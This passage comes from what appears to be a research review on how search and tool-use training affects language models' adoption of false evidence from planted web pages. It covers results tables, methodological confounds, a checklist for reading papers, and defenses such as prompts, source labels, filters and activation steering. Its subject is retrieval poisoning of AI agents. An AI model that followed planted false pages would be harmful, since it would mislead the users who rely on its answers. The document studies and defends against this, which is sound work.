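| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 94.5% | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| | Plain imitation | 83.5% | 80.9% | 74.2% |
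| | Imitation with recovery | 85.6% | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| | DPO | 93.8% | 67.4% | 63.9% |
| | GRPO | 94.7% | 71.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 95.5% | 67.2% | 56.0% |
| | Plain imitation | 88.3% | 61.2% | 55.0% |
| | Imitation with recovery | 91.9% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| | DPO | 95.2% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| | GRPO | 95.5% | 68.1% | 57.7% |

No recipe lowered adoption by much while preserving accuracy. DPO came closest, lowering adoption in all three models, but only Qwen's 4.8-point drop has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Qwen's accuracy may also have fallen by 1.7 points.

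Plain imitation is the closest of the four methods to ordinary tool-use training, and its effect on adoption varied between models. Adoption rose by 12.1 points in GPT-OSS and fell by 6.1 in Gemma. If correct trajectories simply taught models to defer to tool results, all three models should have become more trusting. Accuracy with correct results also fell, by 11.0 points in GPT-OSS, 7.2 in Gemma and 1.2 in Qwen. Qwen3-30B wrote all the examples, so the other two models were learning another model's way of searching, which may have hurt them more than the content of the examples did.

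Adding examples of resistance raised adoption relative to the untrained model by 9.7 points in GPT-OSS and by 4.4 points in Gemma, though Gemma's interval just includes zero. It lowered adoption by 4.5 points in Qwen. Across all 418 questions, however, Qwen gave almost as many false answers after training (about 302) as before (about 305), because it encountered the false answer in 384 runs instead of 367. Similarly, plain imitation lowered Gemma's adoption by 6.1 points but reduced its number of false answers only from about 234 to 230.

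GRPO had little effect, and all three of its intervals for adoption include zero. Yang, Song and colleagues collected the Qwen results for GRPO and the untrained model under different settings for handling long contexts, so that comparison is only descriptive. One likely reason for the weak effect is that only a quarter of the false training sets included the correct answer, with four correct results and one false one. In the rest, a model can earn the reward only from parametric knowledge, so it learns nothing from questions it can't already answer.

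The training also used only a few hundred examples, which may be too few to change a habit that a model acquired over much longer training. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and with twelve comparisons of adoption, one interval might exclude zero by chance. The results are good evidence against an easy fix, but they provide little evidence about training at the scale that large developers use.

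### When distillation changes who sees the false page

Yang, Song and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation on Gemma-4-12B. In this method, the smaller model writes its own answer after a fixed search result and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. The researchers trained three versions, with false results in 10%, 25% and 80% of the training contexts.

| False results in training | Accuracy, correct results | Runs with the false answer in a return | Adoption |
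|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.1% | 359 | 79.1% |
| 10% | 71.8% | 175 | 80.6% |
| 25% | 73.0% | 180 | 82.2% |
| 80% | 58.6% | 91 | 81.3% |

Adoption rose by 1.5 to 3.1 points, which suggests a slight increase in trust. Yet the version trained with 80% false results gave the false answer in only about 74 of 418 runs, the fewest in the paper, compared with 284 for the untrained model. It saw the false answer far less often, presumably because it searched less. Its accuracy with correct results also fell by more than 34 points, so it had largely lost the benefit of its search tool.

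### Learning to search during pretraining

Developers normally teach search after pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, taught it during pretraining. A small annotator model inserted search queries into documents, and a search engine supplied text for each query. The model then learned to predict the queries and the rest of the document. It could read the retrieved text but was not trained to predict it. They named the resulting models QueryLM and compared each with a model of the same design trained on plain documents with the same amount of computation.

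This training set should teach deference to retrieved text even more directly than successful trajectories do. The researchers kept a search only if the retrieved text shared enough words with what came next in the document. The retrieved text in QueryLM's training data was therefore nearly always useful for predicting the next words.

To see how the models treat false evidence, Ponkshe and colleagues took 1,000 facts from the training documents and had a language model edit the supporting evidence to state a wrong value. In one example, the evidence gives Albert Einstein's birth year as 1889 instead of 1879. They measured each model's preference by the difference

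log P(original value) − log P(false value)

A positive number means the model favors the true value. Supporting evidence moved QueryLM further towards the true value than it moved the comparison model, and false evidence also moved QueryLM further towards the false value.

After both models were later fine-tuned on a mixture with many search examples, QueryLM still followed false evidence more often on eight sets of questions. Both models received the same queries, so QueryLM's skill at writing queries can't explain the difference.

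Ponkshe and colleagues present QueryLM's greater trust in evidence as a strength, since a model that follows its evidence can be corrected when facts change. In the terms used for planted pages, this trust is a higher adoption rate. Part of it may be reasonable, because QueryLM did worse than the comparison model when neither had evidence, and so had less knowledge to set against a false page. The comparison model used its whole computing budget on documents, while QueryLM used more than a third of its budget on queries and search results, so some of the difference in trust may come from QueryLM having read fewer documents.

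A smaller experiment tested how the quality of the evidence in training affects this reliance. Ponkshe and colleagues trained 360-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia documents and queries and changed only the retrieved text. The "oracle" version always received a summary that contained the fact in question. They then measured the models' perplexity on new documents, where a lower score means better prediction. Without any evidence, the oracle version scored 10.17, compared with 7.96 for the ordinary QueryLM and 7.57 for a model trained without search. With its own kind of evidence, the oracle version scored 5.03. It had learned the least about predicting text without help, which fits the worry that training on reliable evidence teaches dependence. But the test contained no false evidence, so it doesn't show that the oracle version would be the easiest to mislead.

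### Training and source labels

Training can also change how a model responds to signs of reliability. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave models a claim and some evidence, with each source labeled as high or low trust. The models had to say whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the text and counted how often the models' high-confidence verdicts changed.

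Training with GRPO raised this rate for Qwen3-8B from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test. The rate rose by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points across all six combinations of dataset and prompt, and it rose in all five training runs. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the change ranged from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 1.3. The repeated runs make the larger model's result more reliable than most of the other training results, although each run lasted only 25 steps and used 311 claims.

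The reward did not use the labels directly, but every training claim that came with a low-trust source was false according to the dataset. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to distrust claims with that label. Su and colleagues report this correlation, and it is probably at least part of the cause.

The larger model didn't become more likely to reverse its verdicts. Switches between "supports" and "refutes" fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident answers, while switches to or from "insufficient" rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Su and colleagues count both as errors because the evidence text hadn't changed. But if a verdict shouldn't rest on unreliable sources alone, many of the switches involving "insufficient" could be sensible caution.

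The rise in these switches also fits the argument about abstention. After the researchers rebalanced the training claims, "insufficient" was the correct answer for about 30% of them, so a model could earn reward by withholding a verdict. Models trained with exact match on answerable questions could not, and they stopped abstaining. The two studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove the argument. Su and colleagues also supplied all the evidence in advance, so their models never had to search.

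### The changes side by side

The table lists the change from the untrained model to the trained one, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. For *Search From the Start*, the comparison is with the model pretrained without search. A plus sign on adoption means training made the model more likely to accept false content. The label results measure a different kind of sensitivity, so their sizes aren't comparable with the adoption figures.

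| Study | Model | Training | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zeng and Li | Search-R1, 7B | Outcome reward | Adoption, eight copies | +5 to +10 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome reward | Adoption, eight copies | +9.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome reward | Adoption, eight copies | +8.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome reward | Adoption, eight copies | −3.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome reward | Abstention, evidence deleted | −33 to −44 |
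| Yang, Song and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B | Plain imitation | Adoption | −1.2, +12.1, −6.1 |
| | Same three | Imitation with recovery | Adoption | −4.5, +9.7, +4.4 |
| | Same three | DPO | Adoption | −4.8, −1.4, −1.1 |
| | Same three | GRPO with false returns | Adoption | −2.5, +2.4, +0.8 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | Distillation | Adoption | +1.5 to +3.1 |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | QueryLM | Search in pretraining | Following false evidence | More often |
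| Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Verdict changes after label swap | +4.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | GRPO | Verdict changes after label swap | +1.3 |

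## Confounds in the before-and-after comparison

When given eight copies of a false claim, Qwen2.5-7B adopted the claim 8.9 points more often after search training than before it. Apart from changing how the model treats a bad page, the training gave it practice on similar questions, taught it the format of the tool loop and changed its queries. Each of these other changes can affect a model's score under bad evidence and be mistaken for an effect of tool use.

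### Training on the same questions without a tool

In an invented example, a tester asks a base model and its tool-trained version the same questions, with clean search results and then with bad ones. The base model's accuracy falls 15 points, from 60% to 45%, and the tool-trained model's falls 21 points, from 75% to 54%. Tool-use training seems to have made the model 6 points more sensitive to bad results.

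However, any further training might have done some of this. A model that practices on questions learns to give short answers in the expected form and to abstain less, with or without a tool. To separate the two effects, the tester needs a control, a third model trained from the same base on the same questions, with the same reward and number of steps, but without tool calls. Suppose the control falls from 66% to 50%. Writing T for the tool-trained model and C for the control, the difference-in-differences is

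extra drop = (clean_T − bad_T) − (clean_C − bad_C) = (75 − 54) − (66 − 50) = 5 points

Further training of any kind therefore accounts for 1 of the 6 points, and training with the tool for the other 5.

Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, trained such a control for a tool that enlarges part of an image. The table gives the average accuracy of versions of Qwen 2.5 VL 7B on four sets of questions about large images.

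| Version | Tested without the tool | Tested with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.6% | 13.2% |
| Trained without the tool | 72.6% | not tested |
| Trained with the tool | 73.7% | 75.4% |

With the tool both times, the model scored 62 points higher after training than before. But the control gained 15 points without ever using the tool, and the tool-trained model finished only 2.8 points ahead of it. The gap was 5.2 points after a further stage of training, so a fair comparison requires training both versions for the same length of time. These tests contained no false evidence, so they show only how much of an accuracy gain the control can explain.

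The control is also useful because a training set can contain tool calls that do nothing. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenVisTool* that a strong teacher model often makes tool calls only because its prompt says to, and would have answered correctly anyway. They therefore kept a trajectory only if seeing its tool calls and returns helped a fixed test model answer correctly in at least one more of four attempts. If most of a training set would fail this check, "tool-use training" is mostly practice on the questions, and a small difference from the control would be weak evidence about the effect of learning to use a tool.

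In a search test, a control model trained without tools may not know how to run the loop. It needs brief practice with the call format, ideally on unrelated questions, or its score will reflect failed tool calls.

### More accuracy to lose

The tool-trained model in the invented example started from a higher score, so it had more correct answers to lose. The base model lost 25% of its clean accuracy, the control 24% and the tool-trained model 28%. If the tool-trained model had lost the same share as the control, it would have scored 56.8% with bad evidence instead of 54%. The higher starting score therefore explains about 2.2 of the 5 extra points it lost, leaving 2.8 unexplained.

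The absolute and relative drops can also differ on which model lost more accuracy. If the tool-trained model had scored 58% with bad evidence, it would have lost more points than the control (17 versus 16) but a smaller share of its clean accuracy (23% versus 24%). The relative drop is the better measure if bad pages make each correct answer wrong with about the same probability, while the absolute drop is better if they cause errors on a fixed set of questions that both models could otherwise answer. Testers rarely know which is true, so a paper should give all four scores and not claim that either model is more affected when the two measures disagree.

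A low starting score can make a model look robust. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added distractors about similar people or things to grade-school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 91.0% to 81.4% without a tool, but only from 51.2% to 48.0% with a calculator. Switching to the calculator had lowered the score by about 40 points before any distractors were added, so the smaller drop isn't good evidence that the calculator protected the model. Using the relative drop doesn't solve this problem, since it is also smaller with the calculator (6% against 11%).

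The extra drop also has a large sampling error because it combines four scores. Suppose that bad pages change 25% of the tool-trained model's answers and 20% of the control's from right to wrong, and 4% of each model's answers from wrong to right. With 500 questions and independent results, the extra drop is 5 points with a standard error of about 3 points, so its 95% interval includes zero. The tester would need about 1,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

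Adding more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Yang, Zeng and Li trained the same model twice with the *Search-R1* recipe, and its adoption rates with eight copies were 63% and 69%. This difference of six percentage points is larger than the effect in the invented example, so each version needs several training runs.

### Different questions in each score

Many studies count adoption only on questions that a model answers correctly with clean evidence. Training adds questions to that set, and the added ones are probably harder. Suppose the untrained model answers 200 questions correctly, and the trained model answers those and 90 more. Both adopt the false claim on 60% of the first 200, so training has changed nothing there. If the trained model adopts it on 78% of the other 90, its overall rate is

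(0.60 × 200 + 0.78 × 90) / 290 ≈ 65.6%

The adoption rate rises by more than 5 points only because the trained model is scored on more questions. These adoption rates are invented, but the set sizes are close to those for Qwen2.5-7B and *Search-R1* in the *EchoSpec* tests. That study's published gap of 4 to 10 points with eight copies could therefore come partly from the choice of questions.

The same problem arises when models differ in how often they see the false answer. Yang, Song and colleagues corrected for this in a comparison of prompts by counting only the questions where the models saw the false answer under both prompts. This reduced one apparent effect across six models from 7.8 points to 5.3. They didn't make the same correction in their training comparisons, where each version of a model is scored on whichever questions exposed it to the false answer.

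This could matter for Gemma-4-31B, whose adoption rate fell by 6.1 points after training on successful trajectories. The published rates imply that the false answer reached the untrained model on about 348 questions and the trained model on about 376. In the extreme case, it reached the trained model on the same 348 questions plus 28 others, and the model adopted it on none of the 28. The trained model's adoption rate on the original 348 would then be about 66%, compared with 67% before training, and almost all of the improvement would disappear. The real improvement is probably somewhere between this extreme and the published 6.1 points. The researchers could measure it by comparing the two models on the questions where the false answer reached both.

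The cleanest control is to score both models only on questions that each answers correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. The tester can then check whether the same page causes wrong answers to these questions more often after training. These questions will tend to be easy, so the result may not apply to questions that only the trained model can answer.

If the questions are too obscure for this, the tester can use the ones that both models answer correctly with clean search. The tester should select these questions with one set of clean runs and measure clean accuracy with another. Otherwise the selection will include questions that a model answered correctly by luck, and the model will get some of them wrong on the next attempt even without bad evidence.

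### Different prompts and settings

In the *EchoSpec* audit, Yang, Zeng and Li ran *Search-R1* with its official prompt and gave only the untrained models a prompt that allowed abstention. This difference in prompts alone could have lowered the untrained models' adoption rates.

Retraining the same 7-billion-parameter model answers part of this objection. That test didn't use the released *Search-R1* or its official prompt, and adoption of the false claim still rose by 2 to 8 points. A gap also remained when *Search-R1* and the untrained model used the same prompt. But even with the same prompt, the trained model is less likely to abstain, because its training discouraged abstention. Testers should also report adoption among the runs that give an answer, to check whether training made the model more likely to accept the false claim or only less likely to abstain.

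Retraining also lacks the control from the invented example. The trained copy practiced both answering multi-hop questions and searching, so the rise combines the effects of both kinds of practice.

Using one prompt for both models is necessary but may not be enough, because the gap between two models can depend on the wording. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave six open models the same questions under five wordings. If D(w) is the difference in accuracy between two models under wording w, they measured

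spread = max D(w) − min D(w)

On questions about molecules, the median spread for a pair of models was 17 points when the models could call tools, and 2 points when the prompt already contained the tools' output. The tools always gave the same output, but the wording affected whether a model called them. When asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule, Qwen3-8B called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth, which put the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong.

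The versions of a model before and after training are also two different models, so the same spread could appear between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared different models on clean questions, so their 17-point figure can't be applied directly to a training effect. They also found no such widening on the molecule questions when they used the models' own tool-calling format. Still, a tester should repeat the before-and-after comparison with several wordings and report the range of the difference, because a 5-point effect that varies by 10 points between wordings isn't reliable.

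Small changes in the setup can greatly change some models' results. Yang, Song and colleagues report two adoption rates for untrained GPT-OSS-20B on the same 418 search questions with the same type of false answer: 81.4% in their main test and 68.8% when the model was the baseline for the training experiments. The gap is far too large to be sampling error. For Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, the two rates differed by only 1.2 points.

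Other results for GPT-OSS-20B show a similar sensitivity. When the researchers attached a label to the search results and told the model to consider it, adoption fell from 81.4% to between 66.8% and 74.6%, depending on the label. It fell even when the label gave the false results a reliability of 0.95. Adoption changed by no more than 6.3 points in any of the other five models in that test. So a change of 12.6 points in GPT-OSS-20B can occur without any training.

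The choice between the two reference figures would change most of the conclusions about training, as the table shows.

| Training of GPT-OSS-20B | Adoption | Change from 68.8% | Change from 81.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 80.9% | +12.1 | −0.5 |
| Imitation with recovery | 78.6% | +9.7 | −2.8 |
| DPO | 67.4% | −1.4 | −14.0 |
| GRPO | 71.3% | +2.4 | −10.1 |

The right baseline is the untrained model's 68.8%, because it comes from the training experiments' own evaluation. Using the untrained rate from the main results instead would wrongly suggest that plain imitation did no harm and that DPO greatly improved resistance. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning the untrained model with exactly the settings used for the trained one, including the length limits and the handling of long contexts.

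### The cost of the tool format

Before training, a model may do badly in a tool loop because it handles the format poorly. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured the format's effect in stages. They started with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, switched to a tool-call prompt format, added a tool that returned a meaningless placeholder, and finally made the tool work. The table gives accuracy at each stage for arithmetic problems with a calculator and for HotpotQA with tools that search the supplied text. Most versions of the questions contained distractors.

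| Task and model | No tool | Tool-style prompt | Placeholder tool | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 84.8% | 30.6% | 52.1% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% | 75.8% |
| Arithmetic, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 86.8% | 48.8% | 76.6% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | 70.9% | 56.7% | 72.3% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 86.4% |

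On the arithmetic problems, the working tool never made up for the loss from the earlier stages. On HotpotQA, the two larger models lost little at any stage. How much the format lowers performance therefore depends heavily on the task and the model, so a tester can't correct for it using an estimate from another study.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop at the third stage to the tool-calling protocol. But the tool returns only a placeholder at that stage, and a model that needs a number from its calculator may fail because it gets none. The drop therefore includes the effects of both the protocol and the uninformative result.

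Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a tool-use loop can greatly reduce a model's accuracy even when the tools work. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of questions about financial tables correctly by reasoning alone, 22% with working tools and 19% with tools that always returned "no information". For Qwen3-30B, the three scores were 74%, 70% and 68%. Training both models to use the loop could therefore raise Llama's score far more than Qwen's, even if neither model learned anything about judging evidence.

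This confound can make training look harmful. An untrained model that scores 13% in the loop, like the one Helm and Gurevych tested, can lose at most 13 points to bad evidence. Once the model learns the format through training, its clean accuracy rises, so it can lose much more. The main warning sign is a low clean score in the loop and a much higher one without it.

The best control is a version of the base model that has learned only the format. The tester should also measure each version without the tool-use loop, and in the loop with no evidence. If training raises the score with no evidence as much as the score with clean evidence, the model has mainly learned to operate the loop.

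The format can matter even after training. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same outcome reward in two formats. The model averaged 49.5% over five question sets with the tool-call format from its original training and 42.4% with the format used by *Search-R1*. The ranking of four training methods also changed with the format, so a comparison that gives each method its own format doesn't show which method is better.

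### Different amounts of searching

Trained and untrained models also write different queries, and one may search twice as often as the other. A model that searches more can find more false pages as well as more true ones. Zhao and colleagues compared the search behavior of trained models and their untrained counterparts. With one training method, models averaged 3.0 searches per question, but their recall of the supporting documents was 43.1%, against 43.6% without training. With another, they averaged 1.7 searches, and recall was 49.6%, against 40.0% without training. The number of searches therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a model found.

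Let c be the share of questions on which the false answer reaches the model, and a the adoption rate on those questions. The share of all questions that end in the false answer is c × a. Using 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the trained one, the change splits exactly into

(c₁ − c₀) × (a₀ + a₁)/2 + (a₁ − a₀) × (c₀ + c₁)/2

The first part comes from exposure and the second from adoption. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use the same averaging rule to separate how often a model calls a tool from how accurate it is when it does. On the molecule questions, differences in how often models called a tool explained about 94% of the variation in the gaps between models.

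For the version of Gemma-4-12B that learned from search contexts of which 80% were false, the share of all questions that ended in the false answer fell by 50.2 points. Exposure fell from 85.9% to 21.8% of questions, while the adoption rate rose from 79.1% to 81.3%. The drop in exposure lowered the share of false answers by 51.4 points, and the rise in adoption raised it by 1.2.

This arithmetic doesn't hold the questions constant, so the adoption part can still reflect a different mix of easy and hard questions. A fixed-trajectory test removes the difference in exposure by having each version of the model continue the same histories, taken from both versions. The tester should also report the live result, because a change in how the model searches is a real effect of training and matters to users.

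### Different document collections

*Search-R1* trained its model on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the *EchoSpec* tests used the same copy. The trained model may therefore have reached the true passage more often than the untrained model partly because it had learned habits that suit this collection.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy also lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents listed for three multi-hop question sets. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 (37%) depended on at least one missing document. They added the missing documents, trained models with four methods on each version, and tested every model on both. When tested on the same version, models trained on the original copy scored 2 to 6 points lower than those trained on the repaired one. The *Search-R1* method ranked first of four with the repaired copy and third with the original.

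The gaps mattered because the training still rewarded correct answers to those questions. During training with the *Search-R1* method, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once. Every attempt was correct on 831 of these, so they provided no training signal for GRPO. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts and did affect the training. Zhao and colleagues think that many of the right answers came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. This is likely, although another document in the collection could sometimes have supplied the answer.

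After all 3,321 questions were removed and training was repeated, the choice of collection changed the scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. This is good evidence that the missing documents caused the original difference in scores. The tests contained no planted falsehoods, but the result suggests a possible confound for tests that do. Training on a collection with missing documents rewards a model for answering without evidence, and the model might later ignore a false page because it has learned to answer that way. A tester could mistake this for resistance learned from using the tool.

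To control for the effect of the collection, testers should first remove training questions that the collection can't answer. They should then train on each collection and test on both, as Zhao and colleagues did. If the training effect appears only when the training and test collections match, the model may have learned the collection rather than a general way of handling evidence. Testers who can't retrain a model should at least run the original and trained versions on a collection that neither has used.

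### Answers the model already remembers

A model may answer correctly despite a false page because it has memorized the benchmark's answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how many questions recent search agents could answer without tools. On BrowseComp, the best of six models answered 44.5% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Across four benchmarks, the average was 38.9%. This measure counts some lucky guesses, but guessing is unlikely to explain such high scores on questions that need long searches.

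Remembered answers can also determine which model ranks higher. On BrowseComp with tools, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 69.8%. Without tools, MiniMax scored 44.5% and DeepSeek scored 20.4%, so tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 points to DeepSeek's.

Training data that contain test answers or related facts can confound a before-and-after comparison. The trained model may reject a planted claim because it has learned the answer, even if the way it weighs evidence hasn't changed. That learning would also raise its score without tools, so the tester should measure both versions without tools on the test questions and leave out any that only one version answers correctly.

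However, knowing an answer doesn't always keep a model from getting it wrong when it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* also tested agents on a collection with all the supporting documents removed. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools. They lost most of the answers they could give from memory, so a tester can't assume that a model that knows more will make fewer errors when the evidence is bad.

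Questions about recent facts remove most of the recall. The benchmark's own 335 questions depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built, and its writers avoided events with wide news coverage. Every model scored below 2% on them without tools. With tools, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models ranked in a different order, although people needed similar effort for both sets. The questions can't measure override, and they will lose their advantage as newer models learn the facts.

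### One model family

A training effect in one model may not appear in another. In their main comparison, Helm and Gurevych started every version they trained from Qwen 2.5 VL 7B. Xiang and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, which better tests whether the effect varies with size, but all four belong to the Qwen family. Models in the same family may share training data and behaviors, so similar results among them are weaker evidence that an effect is general than similar results among models from different developers.

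Results can differ a lot even within a model family. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that rewards each search for raising the probability the model assigns to the right answer. After this training, with the same tool format, Qwen3-8B averaged 42.9% and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.7%. With a plain outcome reward, Qwen2.5-7B did better than Qwen3-8B, at 45.5% to 42.4%. Researchers who tested only one of these models would have judged the first method differently depending on which one they chose.

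The effect of the *Search-R1* recipe on adoption also differed between Qwen and Llama models. A study should apply the same recipe to models from at least two families and report each result separately, because averaging a rise in one family with a fall in another could make it look as if training had no effect.

### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Write down the clean and bad scores for each model before and after training. If the paper gives only the drops, the reader can't tell how much each model had to lose.
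2. Look for a model trained on the same questions for the same number of steps without tool calls, and calculate the extra drop against it.
3. Find the number of questions behind each adoption rate. If the numbers differ between models, look for a result on shared questions.
4. Compare the full prompts, especially any permission to abstain. Then check whether the untrained model has the same score everywhere in the paper.
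5. Compare the untrained model's scores inside and outside the tool loop. A large gap means that training may mainly have taught the format.
6. Look for the share of runs in which the false answer and the true passage reached each model. The number of searches isn't enough.
7. Check which document collection each model trained on, and whether it could answer the training questions.
8. Look for scores without tools on the test questions, both before and after training.
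9. Count the training runs and the model families. A difference of a few points from one run of one model is a reason to repeat the experiment, not a general result about tool use.

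## Reducing reliance on bad evidence

A model that learns to reject false pages may also reject true ones, so any remedy needs to be tested with good evidence as well as bad. Remedies also differ in who can apply them. Anyone can change a prompt, a search provider can label its results, and the builder of an agent can filter what the model reads. Only someone with access to the model's weights can steer its internal activations or retrain it.

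### Instructions in the prompt

Yang, Song and colleagues tested three additional prompt instructions on six models: to compare tool results with prior knowledge, to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and to report conflicts to the user. Each cell in the table gives the model's accuracy when tool results were correct, then how often it adopted false results.

| Added instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
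|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Compare with prior knowledge | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
| Verify with more tool calls | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

In search, the instruction to compare reduced adoption of the false answer the most, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct, probably because the models began to doubt accurate pages. Its benefit is also smaller than it looks, because the instruction changed which questions exposed the models to the false answer. The instruction to verify is the better default because it reduced adoption in search by 5.4 points without lowering accuracy.

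In this test, further searches could never return the true answer, so verification might help more in ordinary use. The evidence on that is mixed. A general instruction to verify helped GPT-5.4 in *DRNoise*. But when Yang, Zeng and Li prompted Qwen2.5-7B to verify its answer, it adopted the claim with eight copies on 64.8% of questions, up from 60.1% without the prompt. The model still made only about 1.5 searches per question, so it mostly didn't follow the prompt. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found only modest gains from prompts that encouraged skepticism.

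### Labels on search results

A search provider may have information about a page's reliability that the model lacks. Yang, Song and colleagues attached labels to false search results and told the models to consider the labels. The average adoption rate was 70.3% for results labeled "Low" reliability and 75.4% for unlabeled results.

Part of that difference may come from the added instruction, which the prompt for unlabeled results didn't include. The fairer comparison is with a "High" label, which came with the same instruction and had an adoption rate of 74.9%. All six models adopted the false answer less often under "Low" than under "High", with gaps from 0.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.4 for GPT-OSS-20B. So the models use the label, but only a little. The source's name made even less difference, with adoption at 72.4% for results labeled Wikipedia and 71.1% for those labeled X.

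The researchers labeled only false results, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from wrongly marking a true page as unreliable. A provider that was certain a page was false would remove it. Labels are more useful for doubtful pages, where providers are likely to mislabel true pages and the harm from doing so matters most.

### Filters between the search and the model

Models judge search results less critically when the search appears to be their own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the judgment to a filter that doesn't see the agent's history. It works as follows:

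1. The agent writes a query, and the search engine returns titles and short summaries.
2. A separate model call receives these results and a compact description of the task, without the agent's earlier reasoning and actions.
3. This call decides which pages are worth opening.
4. If the results aren't relevant enough, the filter rewrites the query.

They added a similar check at the end of the run. It breaks the agent's argument into steps and judges each step using only the evidence it relies on. If a step doesn't follow, the agent receives a suggestion and can continue searching.

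Using GPT-4o, the full system correctly answered 61.8% of GAIA's 165 questions. It answered 59.4% without the filter and 57.0% without the final check. The filter added only four correct answers, which could be chance. The reduction in computation is clearer, since the full system used 33% fewer tokens per question than the agent it was built on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that the filter can discard relevant pages.

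This filter screens for relevance, so it helps against distractors. But a page that wrongly gives Britney Spears's birthplace as New Orleans is highly relevant to the perfume question and would probably pass.

TrustRAG, one of the defenses that Yang, Zeng and Li tested, tries to filter out false claims by grouping similar passages and removing suspicious clusters. With eight copies of a false passage present, it lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B adopted the false claim from 58.8% to 22.8%. However, accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%, because the model still retrieved the true passage in just 11.4% of runs, and a filter can't supply a passage that the search didn't return. On the question about the architect William Flannery, the filter removed the copies that gave the wrong year, but the remaining passages didn't include when William Randolph Hearst entered publishing, so the model abstained.

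Removing similar passages also does harm when the passages are accurate. With eight copies of the true answer in the collection, the filter lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one test set and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. On the real web, such a filter might discard many accurate pages because they repeat the same fact in similar words.

Another defense, MADAM-RAG, has several model instances debate the retrieved documents. It lowered adoption with one copy from 41.9% to 7.4%, but it abstained on 76% of questions with the clean collection.

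### Steering internal activations

Yang, Song and colleagues also looked for signs of false results inside three open models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) from just after the code executor returned its first result. The classifiers separated correct results from altered ones almost perfectly, with AUCs between 0.993 and 1.000, even though the models often reported the altered number.

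To use this difference, the researchers subtracted the average activations after correct results from those after altered results. They added this vector, multiplied by a strength α, as the model generated text. At α = 0.25, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer altered results and gave more correct answers, without losing accuracy when results were correct. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer altered results, but their accuracy didn't improve in the same way. A model can stop repeating a false number and still fail to produce the right one. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy even with correct results.

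The researchers tested steering only with the code executor. Steering may work less well for search, because a model can often detect that an arithmetic result has the wrong sign or size but may have no similar way to detect that a plausible name in a search result is false.

### Training models to pick out useful text

Several studies have trained models on distractors. After the 2023 experiment by Yoran and colleagues, *RAFT* (2024) trained models on questions paired with the correct document and several distracting ones, and left the correct document out of some examples. These models generally did better than models trained with only the correct document. *PrismRAG* (2025) used harder distractors that closely resembled the evidence, and also trained the model to plan its reasoning. It reported that the two changes together improved factuality by an average of 5.4% across 12 question sets.

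Fine-tuning on distractors doesn't always work, though. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three models on questions with distractors, training them to write out the helpful text along with the answer. Average scores fell in eight of nine combinations of model and distractor type. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting, meaning the training damaged abilities the models already had.

They did better with reinforcement learning and a reward for identifying the helpful text:

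1. Each training question comes with a hint, a distractor, both or neither. The hint helps with the question but doesn't contain the answer.
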